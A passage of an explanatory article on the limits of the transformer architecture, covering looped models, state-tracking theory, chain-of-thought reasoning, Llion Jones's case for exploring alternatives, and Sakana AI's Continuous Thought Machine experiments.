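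The fitted value was 0.46. Running a block four times therefore makes it equivalent to one about 1.9 times its size (4 to the power 0.46), but takes four times the computation. In the team's example, a looped model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary one with 580 million but takes as much computation to train as one with a billion.

These models are small, but when the researchers trained one looped and one ordinary model with about 20 times their largest earlier budget, the looped model trailed by a similar margin. A company limited mainly by computing power had little reason to switch.

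Halting probably also made poor use of graphics chips. If one word in a sentence needs eight steps and the rest need two, the chip must either keep processing the finished words or regroup the unfinished ones. Halting can therefore reduce the computation a model needs by more than it reduces the running time. Jones thought a successor would need to be "clearly, obviously better", and a modest gain in quality with more complicated programming doesn't meet that standard.

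### What a fixed number of layers cannot do

Uszkoreit also complained that the transformer does too little work on hard problems. Theorists have studied this weakness through state tracking, which means working out the state of something after a series of changes. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives the example of chess, where the state is the position on the board and the changes are the moves. Another example is following the value of a variable through a computer program.

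A simpler case uses five cards, A to E, in five slots. Swapping the cards in slots 1 and 3 turns ABCDE into CBADE, and then swapping slots 3 and 5 gives CBEDA. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives EBADC. Because order matters, counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough to find the final arrangement.

A recurrent network could keep the current arrangement in its hidden state and update it after each move, but then 1,024 moves would take 1,024 steps. Parallel processing can take fewer, because any two successive moves amount to a single rearrangement. The computer can combine the moves in pairs, leaving 512, then combine those to leave 256, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 moves, and twenty for about a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of moves, whereas a transformer has the same number of layers however long the input is.

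Sometimes a shortcut removes the difficulty. To find out whether a light is on after many presses of a switch, it is enough to know whether the number of presses is odd or even. Shortcuts that need only a fixed number of layers also exist for rearranging four cards. With five cards, the mathematical structure behind them breaks down. (The same fact about rearranging five things explains why no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree with ordinary arithmetic and roots.)

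In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can, in one pass, solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. Tracking five cards is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, whose circuits may get deeper as the input gets longer. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) explains that if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no such transformer can track the five cards through arbitrarily long sequences of moves. Most experts believe the classes are different, but nobody has proved it.

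Making the network wider is not a practical solution. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that, if the number of layers stays fixed, the width would have to grow faster than any power of the input's length.

The theorem, however, concerns only inputs of unlimited length. A transformer with 80 layers that needed two of them for each round of combining moves would have 40 rounds, enough in principle for about a trillion moves. So the theorem cannot explain why a particular model loses track after fifty moves, as *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* also points out. Training is a likelier cause, since models tend to learn shortcuts that work at the lengths they were trained on but fail on longer inputs.

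Merrill, Sabharwal and Jackson Petty later found that state-space models such as Mamba, which process text without attention, have the same limit, so attention is not the cause either. Like the transformer, these models can process a whole training text in parallel. A traditional recurrent network can avoid the limit because it works through its input in order, which also made it slow to train. Merrill and Sabharwal called their paper "The Parallelism Tradeoff", and the transformer's inventors had chosen parallelism in 2017.

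### Writing the steps down

The main reply to the authors' complaint is that the limit applies to a single pass through the network, and a model that writes its answer in many tokens makes many passes. In a chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each token becomes part of the input for the next pass. To track the cards, it can write down the new arrangement after every move. Each pass then only has to combine the last arrangement with the next move, which is easy.

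Theorists have proved that this extends what a transformer can compute. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC⁰. With a long enough chain, they can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. With no limit on length, they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The proofs typically use the written tokens as the machine's memory and have the transformer carry out one machine step at a time.

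However, the chain has to be long enough. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that the model remains inside TC⁰ if the number of written steps grows only logarithmically with the input's length. Twenty rounds of combining would handle a million moves, but twenty written tokens would not.

*Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that for some problems, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, one long chain of reasoning can do as much as exponentially many short ones. Running short attempts in parallel adds computation, but none of them can build on another's result.

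Developers began using the idea at scale in late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the reasoning model that Kaiser worked on. OpenAI's Noam Brown wrote that o1 thought for seconds but that the company wanted later versions to think for hours, days or even weeks (*A Bitter Lesson*, New Electronics).

Reasoning models therefore adapt their effort to the problem by changing how many tokens they write. Our model with 70 billion parameters still uses 140 billion operations for each token, but it might write 50 tokens for an easy question and 50,000 for a hard one, or 7 trillion operations against 7 quadrillion. Polosukhin had wondered on the panel how a model could take five steps when five were enough and more when it needed them. A reasoning model can do roughly that, with different training but no other change to the 2017 design. This is some evidence that current architectures, with additions,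 are enough for AGI, but it isn't evidence that they are the most efficient available.

### What the reply leaves open

A proof that a transformer can solve a problem with a chain of thought shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that training can succeed on certain state-tracking tasks, but these are far simpler than the tasks people want reasoning models to do.

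The other problem is the amount of computation. If the model tracks 1,000 card moves and uses five tokens to write each arrangement, it writes 5,000 tokens, which takes 700 trillion operations. A short computer program could do the same job in a few thousand. The model must also write the tokens in order, and New Electronics points out that the transformer's design did little to improve this stage.

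Researchers at Google DeepMind have linked the expense to the structure of the network. According to Huxiu's summary, their paper, "The Topological Trouble With Transformers", argues that transformers are good at looking back over a text but poor at keeping track of a changing state. Its examples include a model that first reads "bank" as a riverbank and later as a lender, and one that gives contradictory hints in a number-guessing game.

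Information in a transformer moves upward from layer to layer. A conclusion reached in the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only as a written token, which holds much less information than the vector that produced it. Huxiu considers chain of thought a very inefficient patch, because the model has to write out every small change of state and read it back in.

Looped models send the vectors back directly, which revives the central idea of the Universal Transformer. Researchers call this latent reasoning, because the intermediate steps stay inside the network and never become text. (People cannot read those steps, whereas they can at least inspect a written chain.)

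*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes Ouro, a family of models that run the same layers up to four times and can learn when to stop. For most questions on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, an intermediate number of loops gave nearly all the benefit, and only a minority needed all four.

A robot-control model shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In *Think Less, Act Early* (2026), raising the number of latent steps from one to five improved the robot's success rate. Going from five to ten barely changed the rate, from 98.2 to 98.1 per cent, but increased the delay before each action from 156 to 267 milliseconds. When the model set the number of steps itself, it succeeded 98.3 per cent of the time with a delay of 145 milliseconds. It used at most two steps for simple reaching movements and five or more for complicated handling.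 The delay was only 7 per cent shorter than with five fixed steps, so adaptive computation helped only modestly on these tasks.

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem still applies to a model that repeats its layers four times, because its depth is fixed. To get past the limit, the number of loops must grow with the input, though even slow growth would help. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that a transformer can determine whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Adding that many written steps instead of depth would leave it inside TC⁰. In theory, a small number of loops can replace a very long chain of thought.

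In practice, looped models still have the same problem with computation as in 2018. The largest ones that Schwethelm and colleagues discuss, Ouro and Huginn, have about 3 billion parameters. They often match much larger ordinary models, but every loop adds to the computation needed for training. With the same amount of computation, looped models tend to be worse than ordinary ones at predicting text and recalling facts, but equal or better on reasoning tests. This makes sense if loops give a model more steps to work with but no extra room to store knowledge.

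The extra computation needed to train looped models may fall. Schwethelm and colleagues raised φ from 0.46 to 0.65 with hyperconnections, which carry several parallel streams of information from one loop to the next. Adjusting the parameters using only the last few loops, a common way to save computation in training, instead lowered φ to 0.38. Other researchers are combining loops with mixtures of experts, and *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) proposes a single formula for how the two interact. If φ came close to 1, looped models would need little more computation to train than ordinary models of the same quality, and the main argument against the Universal Transformer would disappear.

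*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* instead proposes leaving the transformer unchanged and adding an "exact-state layer". The language model reads events one at a time, usually understanding each correctly, and a separate component works out their combined effect exactly. This is close to the panel's advice to give "2+2" to a calculator. It suits tasks whose possible states and changes someone can define in advance, such as tracking cards or log entries, but helps less when the model must first work out what to track.

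## Why does Llion Jones think the field should look beyond transformers?

Jones thinks the transformer works so well that too few researchers are looking for something better. He believes a better design probably exists and that researchers have too little freedom to find it. He doesn't claim that the transformer has stopped improving, and his company, Sakana AI, accepts that scaling it might even lead to AGI.

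Jones has made this case repeatedly since October 2025, when he told the TED AI conference in San Francisco that he was "absolutely sick" of transformers, VentureBeat reported. He had decided at the start of that year to spend far less time on them. He returned to the subject at the DLD conference in Munich in January 2026 and at a public debate in May. In September, Sakana AI (2026) made much the same argument when it announced its Frontier Intelligence Group, a collective of staff working on long-term, speculative ideas.

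### The argument

Jones borrows an idea from search algorithms, which can either improve the best solution found so far (exploitation) or try something quite different (exploration). An algorithm that only explores will find many mediocre solutions, while one that only exploits may get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change can improve even though a much better one exists elsewhere. In the talk, broadcast as TED Talks Daily's *How competition is stifling AI breakthroughs* (2026), Jones said the AI industry was "almost certainly" exploiting too much.

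His reasoning has four steps:

1. Because the transformer works so well, improving it is always the safe choice for a researcher.
2. Competition and investors punish anyone who spends a long time on an idea that may fail.
3. A new design must be far better than the transformer before anyone will switch to it.
4. The field may therefore stay with the transformer even if a better design is within reach.

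To use made-up numbers, suppose a small change to the transformer has an 80 per cent chance of working and would cut computation by 3 per cent, while a new design has a 2 per cent chance of working and would cut it by half. A researcher who needs a result will choose the small change. But Jones says that anyone doing standard AI research has to assume that three or four other groups are doing something very similar. If three groups are already trying the small change, and their chances are independent, there is a 99.2 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. A fourth group raises that to 99.84 per cent, which would cut computation by only another 0.02 per cent on average. Working on the new design instead would cut it by 1 per cent on average. This fits a maxim Jones quoted, that people should only do research that wouldn't happen without them.

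The result depends on crowding, because if nobody else were trying the small change, it would be worth an expected 2.4 per cent, more than the new design. Jones's argument therefore holds only if researchers are duplicating each other's work and the long shots have a reasonable chance.

### Is improving the transformer wasted effort?

Jones remembers a similar situation just before 2017, when researchers kept publishing recurrent networks with different gates and layers, mostly for small gains. He told the TED audience that this work felt "a bit pointless" once the transformer appeared, although he thought that might be too harsh. In his view, the field had needed to make a larger conceptual leap and drop recurrence completely.

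Three months later, in Munich, Jones said, "I no longer think that the Transformer was actually an architectural breakthrough", and called it an engineering breakthrough instead. According to Stellar Moments' *Closing the Intelligence Gap* (2026), he pointed out that all its main components, including attention, already existed. The transformer rearranged them so that a computer could process every word at once. He thinks recurrent networks would work just as well if they could scale as effectively.

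The Munich version weakens the lesson he drew at TED. If the transformer's parts came out of years of work on recurrent networks, that work wasn't pointless, and today's variations on the transformer may supply parts for its successor. These variations can also bring large gains themselves. Dubach's March 2026 blog post *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts that has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Jones might call this engineering too, as he did when someone in Munich asked whether DeepSeek's next model could be a breakthrough. But if the transformer was engineering, the next big advance could be as well.

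Jones probably overstates how much the transformer sped up training. He said that processing a thousand words at once made training a thousand times faster, whereas in 2017 Uszkoreit claimed a speed-up of at most ten times. A transformer doesn't have to process those thousand words one after another during training, but the actual gain was smaller than a thousandfold because a chip can do only so much at once, and developers already kept chips busy by training recurrent networks on many sentences in parallel.

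### Does competition narrow research?

Jones finds it paradoxical that AI research has narrowed while the field has more money and talent than ever. He blames investors' demand for a return, academics' need to publish, and the fear that someone else will publish first, which makes people rush out their papers. He doubts that researchers hired for a million dollars a year feel free to try their strangest ideas, because they have to prove their worth quickly.

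His main example is a project at Sakana, where an employee wanted to give artificial neural networks something like the synchronisation between cells in the brain. Jones told him to work on it for a week. The result was the Continuous Thought Machine, which earned a spotlight at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The employee said his previous employers would probably have told him not to waste his time. This is a good example of research freedom, but we can't tell from one success how often such projects succeed.

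Jones gave the TED audience no figures to support the claim that research has narrowed. Dubach found no non-transformers among the top ten models on any major benchmark. That is strong evidence about what companies build, but researchers may be exploring many designs that never reach a leaderboard. A direct test would count how papers, staff or computing time are divided among architectures and compare the result with the years before 2017. The difference might be small, since Jones recalls that most researchers were working on variations of one architecture then too, though this didn't prevent the invention of the transformer.

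Investors are also less timid than he suggests. In Munich he found it odd that, with so much excitement, "we're not putting anything on the long bets". But *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes several companies making such bets. LeCun's start-up AMI Labs, for example, is working on world models, which learn to predict how actions change the world. Other start-ups are focusing on reinforcement learning.

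At TED, Jones was more careful, saying that plenty of interesting research was already going on and that the field had room for much more. His proposal is also modest. According to MUIP, he recommended at the investors' conference in March 2026 that a small subset of teams be given 5 to 10 per cent freedom to do research without pressure. Sakana itself puts most of its resources into current technology, and Sakana AI (2026) announced in October that it would train its own language models from scratch.

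Jones also benefits if people believe him. He told the TED audience that offering this kind of freedom was "a really, really good way of getting talent", and that it had brought Sakana some of its best recent hires.

### The hardware lottery

Jones said in 2024 that a successor would have to be "clearly, obviously better" than the transformer. The computer scientist Sara Hooker described one reason in her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery". An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the chips and software of its time, not because it is better than its rivals. *The Post-Transformer Era*, by genfutures, applies the phrase to the transformer.

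If Jones's account in Munich is right, the transformer suited Google's own AI chips largely by design rather than by luck. The team wanted to push data through the chips as fast as possible, so it made the matrix multiplications as large as possible. Whatever the reason for the fit, chipmakers and programmers have since spent years making transformers run faster, so a new architecture starts at a disadvantage.

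Suppose transformers run at 40 per cent of a chip's top speed and a new design runs at 10 per cent. The new design would cost the same to run only if it needed a quarter as many operations. If it needed half as many, it would still cost twice as much. A company that switched would also have to rewrite its software and risk an expensive training run on a design that nobody had tested at that size.

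Sakana gives an example in its September statement. The brain activates only the cells it needs for a thought, and neural networks can imitate this by leaving most of their units idle. But current chips are built for calculations that use every number, so Sakana and Nvidia had to develop a new data format and low-level software to benefit from this. Existing hardware does hold back some ideas, but programmers can sometimes solve the problem without new chips.

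Sakana also warns that a radically new design may look worse at first. Artificial neural networks have existed since the 1970s, it argues, but began to beat the alternatives across many fields only in the mid-2010s. Sakana credits researchers who kept to their convictions when most others disagreed. Hooker puts more weight on hardware, because neural networks needed chips that could do many calculations at once. If she is right, the research freedom Jones proposes is not enough, since a researcher with plenty of time but the wrong chips may still fail. Sakana also chose a favorable example, since other researchers have held on just as firmly to ideas that never worked.

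### Are the rivals unlucky or just worse?

Jones made his argument at a debate in San Francisco that Pathway, a company developing an alternative to the transformer, scheduled for 5 May 2026. According to Sakana, he questioned whether scaling the transformer with more data and computation is enough to reach AGI. Pathway's invitation, *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers*, gave Kaiser top billing. It put Adrian Kosowski, who invented Pathway's architecture, and Mathias Lechner, chief technology officer of Liquid AI, on the post-transformer side. Jones joined the line-up later.

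The event was partly a joke, with a boxing ring and a plan to choose the winner by measuring applause. The host and at least two of the four debaters had designs of their own to promote. The Neuron's *What the Transformer vs. Post-Transformer debate revealed about AI's next architecture* (2026) focuses less on who won than on the tests that would settle the question.

The simplest reply to Jones is that rivals to the transformer lose because they are worse, even with the same amount of computation. The most useful test would compare a rival with the transformer at an equal number of operations, then at equal cost. A rival that does better in the first comparison but worse in the second is poorly suited to current hardware, while one that does worse in both is probably an inferior design. Looped transformers, the descendants of the Universal Transformer, already predict text less accurately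 at an equal number of operations, so the hardware lottery can't be the whole reason developers passed them over.

Jones could answer that even this comparison is unfair, because developers have spent nine years tuning transformers. He would have a point, but if every failure can be blamed on too little tuning, no result could ever count against his view. Seeing whether a rival architecture's disadvantage shrinks as developers build larger versions would be more informative.

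### Which faults belong to the transformer?

In its September statement, Sakana names three fundamental problems with current AI: models confidently state false information, do poorly in genuinely new situations, and use a lot of energy. It adds that living things learn continuously, need far less data, and explore out of curiosity. In Munich, Jones also complained that models have to reason in words. He compared this to having to write down every thought in English, filling a whole book, before answering a question.

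Some of these problems have little to do with the network's architecture. The table's grouping is an interpretation, since neither Jones nor Sakana sorts the problems this way.

| Complaint | Where the cause probably lies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confident falsehoods | Mostly training | Any network that learns to write plausible text can write plausible errors |
| Failure in novel situations | Unclear | Newer models have overcome some earlier failures |
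| Energy use | Architecture, size and chips | Transformers do the same work on every token, but companies also choose to build very large models |
| No continual learning | Mostly training | Developers usually stop training other kinds of network before release too |
| Need for data | Unclear | Both the architecture and the training method affect how much a model learns from each example |
| Reasoning in words | Architecture | A conclusion in the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token |

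The last of these is the best argument for changing the design, but looped models, which are still transformers, can reason without writing anything down.

#### Novel situations

Raphaël Millière, an Oxford philosopher who shared the stage with Jones in Munich, gave an example of a model failing in a new situation. An image model can draw a pelican riding a bicycle, but when asked for a bicycle riding a pelican, it still draws the pelican on the bicycle. A young child can draw the reversed scene, if not very well. Image models also struggle to draw clocks that show a particular time, because most of the clocks in their training data are from advertisements, where the hands usually point to ten past ten.

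Jones's example was Sudoku-Bench, a set of puzzles in which expert setters combine rules in new ways. Solving one takes insight into how its rules interact. In January 2026, leading language models could solve ordinary sudoku but did badly on these puzzles.

Jones knows that examples like this go out of date quickly. He told the investors in March that people need to try AI every month to find out whether it can now do what seemed impossible the month before. Sakana's AI Scientist, a system for carrying out research from start to finish, couldn't do the whole job at first. Jones said that waiting for the next generation of language models was enough to make it possible, which weakens the argument that such failures call for a new paradigm.

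#### Data efficiency

Jones thinks data efficiency and generalisation are AI's two basic unsolved problems. He says a 16-year-old learns to drive with "perhaps one-millionth" of the data a self-driving car needs, and can then drive anywhere in the world, while a car trained in California can't drive in Paris.

The figure is plausible. The Transformer article's writer had to log 50 hours of supervised driving to get a licence in Florida, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as far, and billions more in simulation. The ratio passes a million when the simulated miles are included.

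However, a teenager has been learning about roads, people and moving objects since birth. Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day come to about 93,000 hours of experience. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's real miles took about 6.7 million hours, so the gap is only about seventyfold. This comparison leaves out simulation and whatever evolution built into the teenager's brain, and Waymo's cars may have driven much further than they needed to. The gap is still large, but much of the teenager's apparent advantage in learning speed may come from what they learned before they started driving.

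Data efficiency matters most where more data doesn't exist. Jones told his audience of financiers that a bank may have only a few records about a client, when an AI system would need a million times as many to analyse them well. An inefficient system can compensate by training on more data from the open internet, but there is no such supply of data about a single client, so inefficiency limits what the system can do.

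#### Continual learning

Continual learning means learning from experience after training ends and retaining what was learned. A chatbot can use what someone tells it during a conversation, because those words are part of its input, but its parameters stay the same. Developers can save notes for it to read next time or train it again later. Neither works quite like human memory, and further training can damage what the model learned earlier.

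Millière said in Munich that researchers don't fully know how to do this well. The criticism is fair, but it applies to most neural networks. A recurrent network with fixed parameters would also lose the conversation once its hidden state was reset. A new architecture might make continual learning easier, but replacing attention alone wouldn't provide it.

#### Energy

AI models differ from the brain most strikingly in how much energy they use. Dubach reports that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train. At about 700 watts per chip, that is roughly 2 million kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling, other equipment or the energy later used to answer questions. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses around 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years, less than 1/500 as much. But one trained model can serve millions of people, while every brain has to learn for itself.

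### Which claim does Jones deny?

Jones denies that the transformer is the most efficient design available. Sakana writes that even if the current approach can reach AGI through scale, the company would still want systems that learn with the data or energy efficiency of the human brain. Jones similarly said in March that a breakthrough would let the field get there "far more efficiently".

He agrees that current architectures are enough for further gains in the next few years. He told the investors that he hadn't "suddenly become anti-Transformer" and that research on the design could still produce enormous value. He relies on transformers himself. He once gave up on building a machine-learning framework because it was too complicated. When he tried again a year later, Anthropic's Claude wrote more than 95 per cent of the code, and he had a usable prototype within weeks.

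Jones leaves open whether scaling alone can produce AGI. He can "imagine" that the futurist Ray Kurzweil was right to predict human-level AI by 2029, so he also can't rule out reaching AGI by scaling with new training methods and tools. He thinks AGI in the literal sense has arguably arrived already, because language models can attempt any task, but he believes people who talk about AGI usually mean superintelligence, a system more intelligent than any human at everything.

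His position is therefore milder than his remark about being sick of transformers suggests, and harder to refute. He expects progress to continue, so further progress wouldn't contradict him. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, but his argument requires only that a better design exists and is worth looking for.

Sakana also raises the possibility that AI will find the transformer's replacement. As AI systems improve, they may become able to improve their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Scaling up transformers could then be one way to find what replaces them.

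## What has Sakana AI built instead, and how well does it work?

Sakana AI's main alternative to the transformer is the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that Jones and four colleagues introduced in May 2025. It solves mazes and small puzzles that older recurrent networks fail to solve, but the two papers in which they tested it include no language tasks. The company is also working on a new training method and on faster transformers. Its products are more conventional. Fugu, launched in June 2026, coordinates language models from other companies.

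### How the Continuous Thought Machine works

A unit in an ordinary neural network outputs one number, which loosely corresponds to how fast a brain cell fires. In the brain, the timing of the signals matters too. In *Continuous Thought Machines*, Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025) aimed to build a network that could use timing without copying the biology in detail.

Their model runs in internal steps called ticks. A traditional recurrent network takes one step for each word or video frame, but the Continuous Thought Machine can spend 50 ticks on a single photograph. An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a grid of vectors. Each tick then has four stages:

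1. The model reads from the grid using attention, the same operation as in the transformer.
2. A "synapse" network combines what the model has read with the latest outputs of all the neurons, and sends each neuron a new signal.
3. Each neuron has a small private network, which takes the most recent signals to that neuron (25 of them in the image and maze models) and computes its next output.
4. The model measures how closely pairs of neurons have moved together since the first tick. It uses these measurements to compute its current answer and to steer its attention at the next tick.

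Darlow and colleagues call the measurements synchronisation. A traditional recurrent network computes its answer from the hidden state at one moment, whereas this model uses the history of its neurons. For neurons i and j after t ticks, the formula is:

Sᵢⱼ = Σ e^(−r(t−τ)) zᵢ(τ) zⱼ(τ) / √( Σ e^(−r(t−τ)) )

Here zᵢ(τ) is the output of neuron i at tick τ, and both sums run over every tick from 1 to t. Training sets a separate r for each pair of neurons. If r is zero, all ticks count equally, and a larger r gives older ticks less weight.

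Suppose neuron A outputs 1, −1, 1, −1 over four ticks. The table compares A with three other made-up neurons. In the last column, each tick counts half as much as the one after it.

| Neuron | Outputs | Synchronisation with A, no fading | With fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 2 | 1.37 |
| C | −1, 1, −1, 1 | −2 | −1.37 |
| D | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0.27 |

A and D agree at the first and last ticks and disagree in between, so without fading their score is zero. With fading, the recent agreement counts for more. ("Synchronisation" is a slightly generous name. Two neurons that both stayed at 1 throughout would also score 2, although nothing about their timing would be informative.)

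The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of neurons. The photograph model has 4,096 neurons and therefore about 8.4 million pairs, including each neuron paired with itself. It uses a random 8,196 of them to produce its answers and 2,048 to direct its attention. Only 3 of the 8,196 pairs learned a meaningful rate of fading, compared with about 3 per cent of pairs in the maze model.

### Does it stop early on easy problems?

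The model gives an answer at every tick, so Darlow and colleagues had to decide which answers to train. They chose two, the one with the lowest error and the one the model was most certain about, and averaged their errors:

L = (L(t₁) + L(t₂)) / 2

L(t) is the prediction error at tick t, t₁ is the tick with the lowest error, and t₂ is the tick with the highest certainty. Certainty is close to 1 when the model gives nearly all the probability to one answer, and 0 when it spreads the probability evenly. Suppose the errors at three ticks are 1.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the certainties are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Then t₁ is the second tick, t₂ is the third, and the loss is 0.5, the average of 0.4 and 0.6. Training lowers the loss by improving the best answer and making the most confident answer more accurate.

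With this loss, the model can reach a good answer early on an easy example and late on a hard one. For most photographs in the test, it took fewer than ten ticks to reach a certainty of 0.8. For others it took up to 50, and for about a fifth it never reached 0.8. Darlow and colleagues present this as a natural form of adaptive computation, which Uszkoreit and Polosukhin wanted.

The model does not stop by itself, however. Thomas Hannagan, a researcher at the carmaker Stellantis, examined the version that Sakana released for classifying photographs. His paper, *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026), points out that the model always runs for the full 50 ticks and that its loss does not reward finishing sooner. To save computation, a user must set a threshold for stopping it. The Universal Transformer of 2018, by contrast, learned when to stop working on each token.

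### The experiments of 2025

Darlow and colleagues mostly compared their model with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the best-known kind of recurrent network before the transformer. They did not compare it with a transformer on any task.

| Task | Continuous Thought Machine | Comparison | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a route through a maze | High accuracy on routes of up to 100 moves | Best LSTM failed after about 20 moves | 32 million, against 42 to 109 million for the LSTMs |
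| Tracking odd and even over 64 values | 100 per cent in some runs | Best LSTM averaged 67 per cent | About 6 million, against 5 million |
| Arithmetic on handwritten digits | Over 96 per cent | LSTM at most 21 per cent with the same number of ticks | 3.4 million each |
| Sorting photographs into 1,000 categories | 72.5 per cent | None | Not reported |
| Sorting small pictures into 10 categories | Most accurate of three models | LSTM and a non-recurrent network | Closely matched with the LSTM |
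| Two control tasks and a navigation game | Similar to an LSTM | LSTM | 0.2 to 8 million, matched |

The maze result is the most impressive. The model sees a picture of a maze and must output the route as a list of moves. Darlow and colleagues withheld the usual information about where each part of the picture lies, so the model had to work out the layout from what it saw. Its attention moved along the correct path as it worked. The model could output at most 100 moves, but when they ran it for twice as many ticks as in training, its attention kept following the path beyond that point.

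They then let the model restart from where its route had ended. This let it solve routes of almost any length in 39-by-39 mazes, the size it was trained on, but its accuracy fell on 99-by-99 mazes.

The odd-and-even task resembles the light switch from the discussion of state tracking. The input is a list of 64 values, each 1 or −1, and for every position the model must determine whether the number of −1s so far is odd or even. It receives the whole list at once, so it must find its own order for processing the values. One trained model worked from beginning to end, and another worked backwards. Training was unreliable. With 75 ticks, two runs reached perfect accuracy and a third got stuck. One model also failed on a list of only 1s, where the answer is always even.

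In the arithmetic task, the model receives up to four handwritten digits, then instructions for adding and subtracting them, and must give the last digit of the result. The LSTM's 21 per cent makes the gap look larger than it is, because it had to run for ten ticks on every input. When both models ran for one tick per input, the LSTM did well and beat the Continuous Thought Machine. The experiment is good evidence that Sakana's model makes better use of extra ticks, but Darlow and colleagues don't claim that it can do something an LSTM can't.

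Sakana's researchers acknowledge that the photograph result was not competitive with the best image classifiers, and they had not tuned the model for accuracy. They were more interested in its calibration, meaning how well its stated probabilities match how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70 per cent, about 70 per cent of them are right. On the small pictures, the Continuous Thought Machine was better calibrated than the LSTM and even than a group of human volunteers, but it took about 2.4 times as long as the LSTM to process each input.

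### What researchers found in 2026

Jones and several of the same colleagues returned to the model in October 2026. *Continuous Memory Machines* (Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) tested the model against ten other designs, this time including a transformer, and found that its long-term memory was poor.

In one test, models had to copy a list of 100 vectors of random numbers between −1 and 1. A model that remembered nothing could always answer zero and have an average squared error of about 0.33. The Continuous Thought Machine scored 0.31, so it remembered almost nothing. The transformer, which can look back at the whole list, had an error close to zero. In 2025, Darlow and colleagues had suggested that synchronisation might be a powerful way to memorise information, but their arithmetic task required the model to remember only a few digits.

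Regan and colleagues addressed this problem with the Continuous Memory Machine, which adds a separate store for older information. At every tick, a small transformer updates both this store and the record of recent signals. The copying error fell below 0.05. The table shows the accuracy of four of the designs on three other tasks, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | LSTM | Transformer | Continuous Thought Machine | Continuous Memory Machine |
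|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole mazes solved | 2.7% | 0.7% | 37.4% | 61.6% |
| Inferring a formula from 20 examples | 9.7% | 29.8% | 8.8% | 30.6% |
| Sorting photographs into 100 categories | 89.7% | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.7% |

The maze scores support the earlier finding that Sakana's design beats an LSTM, but they also show that its results vary widely between runs. The standard deviation across the three runs was 38.7 percentage points for the Continuous Thought Machine, larger than its average score, and 35.0 for the newer model, whose best run solved 90.7 per cent of the mazes. These models were smaller than the one from 2025 and ran for fewer ticks, so the lower scores don't contradict the original result. The transformer's score of 0.7 per cent is weak evidence against transformers in general, because the task leaves out the position information they normally receive.

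The added memory may not explain the improvement on mazes. Regan and colleagues found that the part of the model that handles recent signals did not use either memory on this task, and they attribute the gain to the ordinary processing layers inside the small transformer. On the formula task, the newer model and the plain transformer performed almost equally well.

The new model had a clearer advantage in sorting. Regan and colleagues trained it on lists of up to 16 items and tested it on lists of 50, where it scored 72.1 per cent, compared with 68.2 for a transformer with a recurrent memory. Recurrent networks ought to be good at handling inputs longer than those in training, so this is useful evidence for the approach, although the lead is small.

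On photographs, every design in the table did equally well. All of them started from the first layers of the same trained image network, which probably supplied most of the information. Hannagan's analysis of the 2025 model supports this. He trained simple classifiers to sort photographs into 50 categories. They scored about 75 per cent using only the average of the image features, 79 per cent using the model's neurons at the first tick, and about 86 per cent at the best later tick.

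Hannagan also tested whether the model moves its attention in response to the image, as Sakana's videos of that movement might suggest. On 1,000 photographs, one from each category, its accuracy was 72.3 per cent, close to Sakana's own figure. When he steered its attention on each photograph with the sequence of queries from a different one, accuracy fell only to 67.5 per cent. Keeping the first query throughout reduced it to 48.0 per cent. The model needs to keep moving its attention, but it does so in much the same way for every picture.

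He independently checked the released model but did not repeat its training. Other researchers are beginning to try the design elsewhere. *scCTM* (2026), for example, applies it to data from individual brain-tumour cells to model how they change from one state to another.

### The missing test is language

Darlow and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had not yet applied the Continuous Thought Machine to language modelling. They thought it would be easy to adapt because it already uses attention, and they planned to train versions on text. The 2026 follow-up still has no language task. Each of its experiments used one Nvidia H100 chip, and the maze models had a budget of 10 million parameters, 1/7,000 of the number in a 70-billion-parameter language model.

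A larger test would be slow because the model has to carry out its ticks in order. If it read text one token at a time, kept its state from one token to the next and spent ten ticks on each, training on a 1,000-token passage would take 10,000 consecutive steps. An 80-layer transformer processes all the tokens together, so only its 80 layers have to run in order. Jones has said that recurrent networks would do as well as transformers if they could scale as effectively, but his own design has not yet removed the obstacle to scaling them. Regan and colleagues suggest updating the memory less often and using new methods for training recurrent networks partly in parallel.

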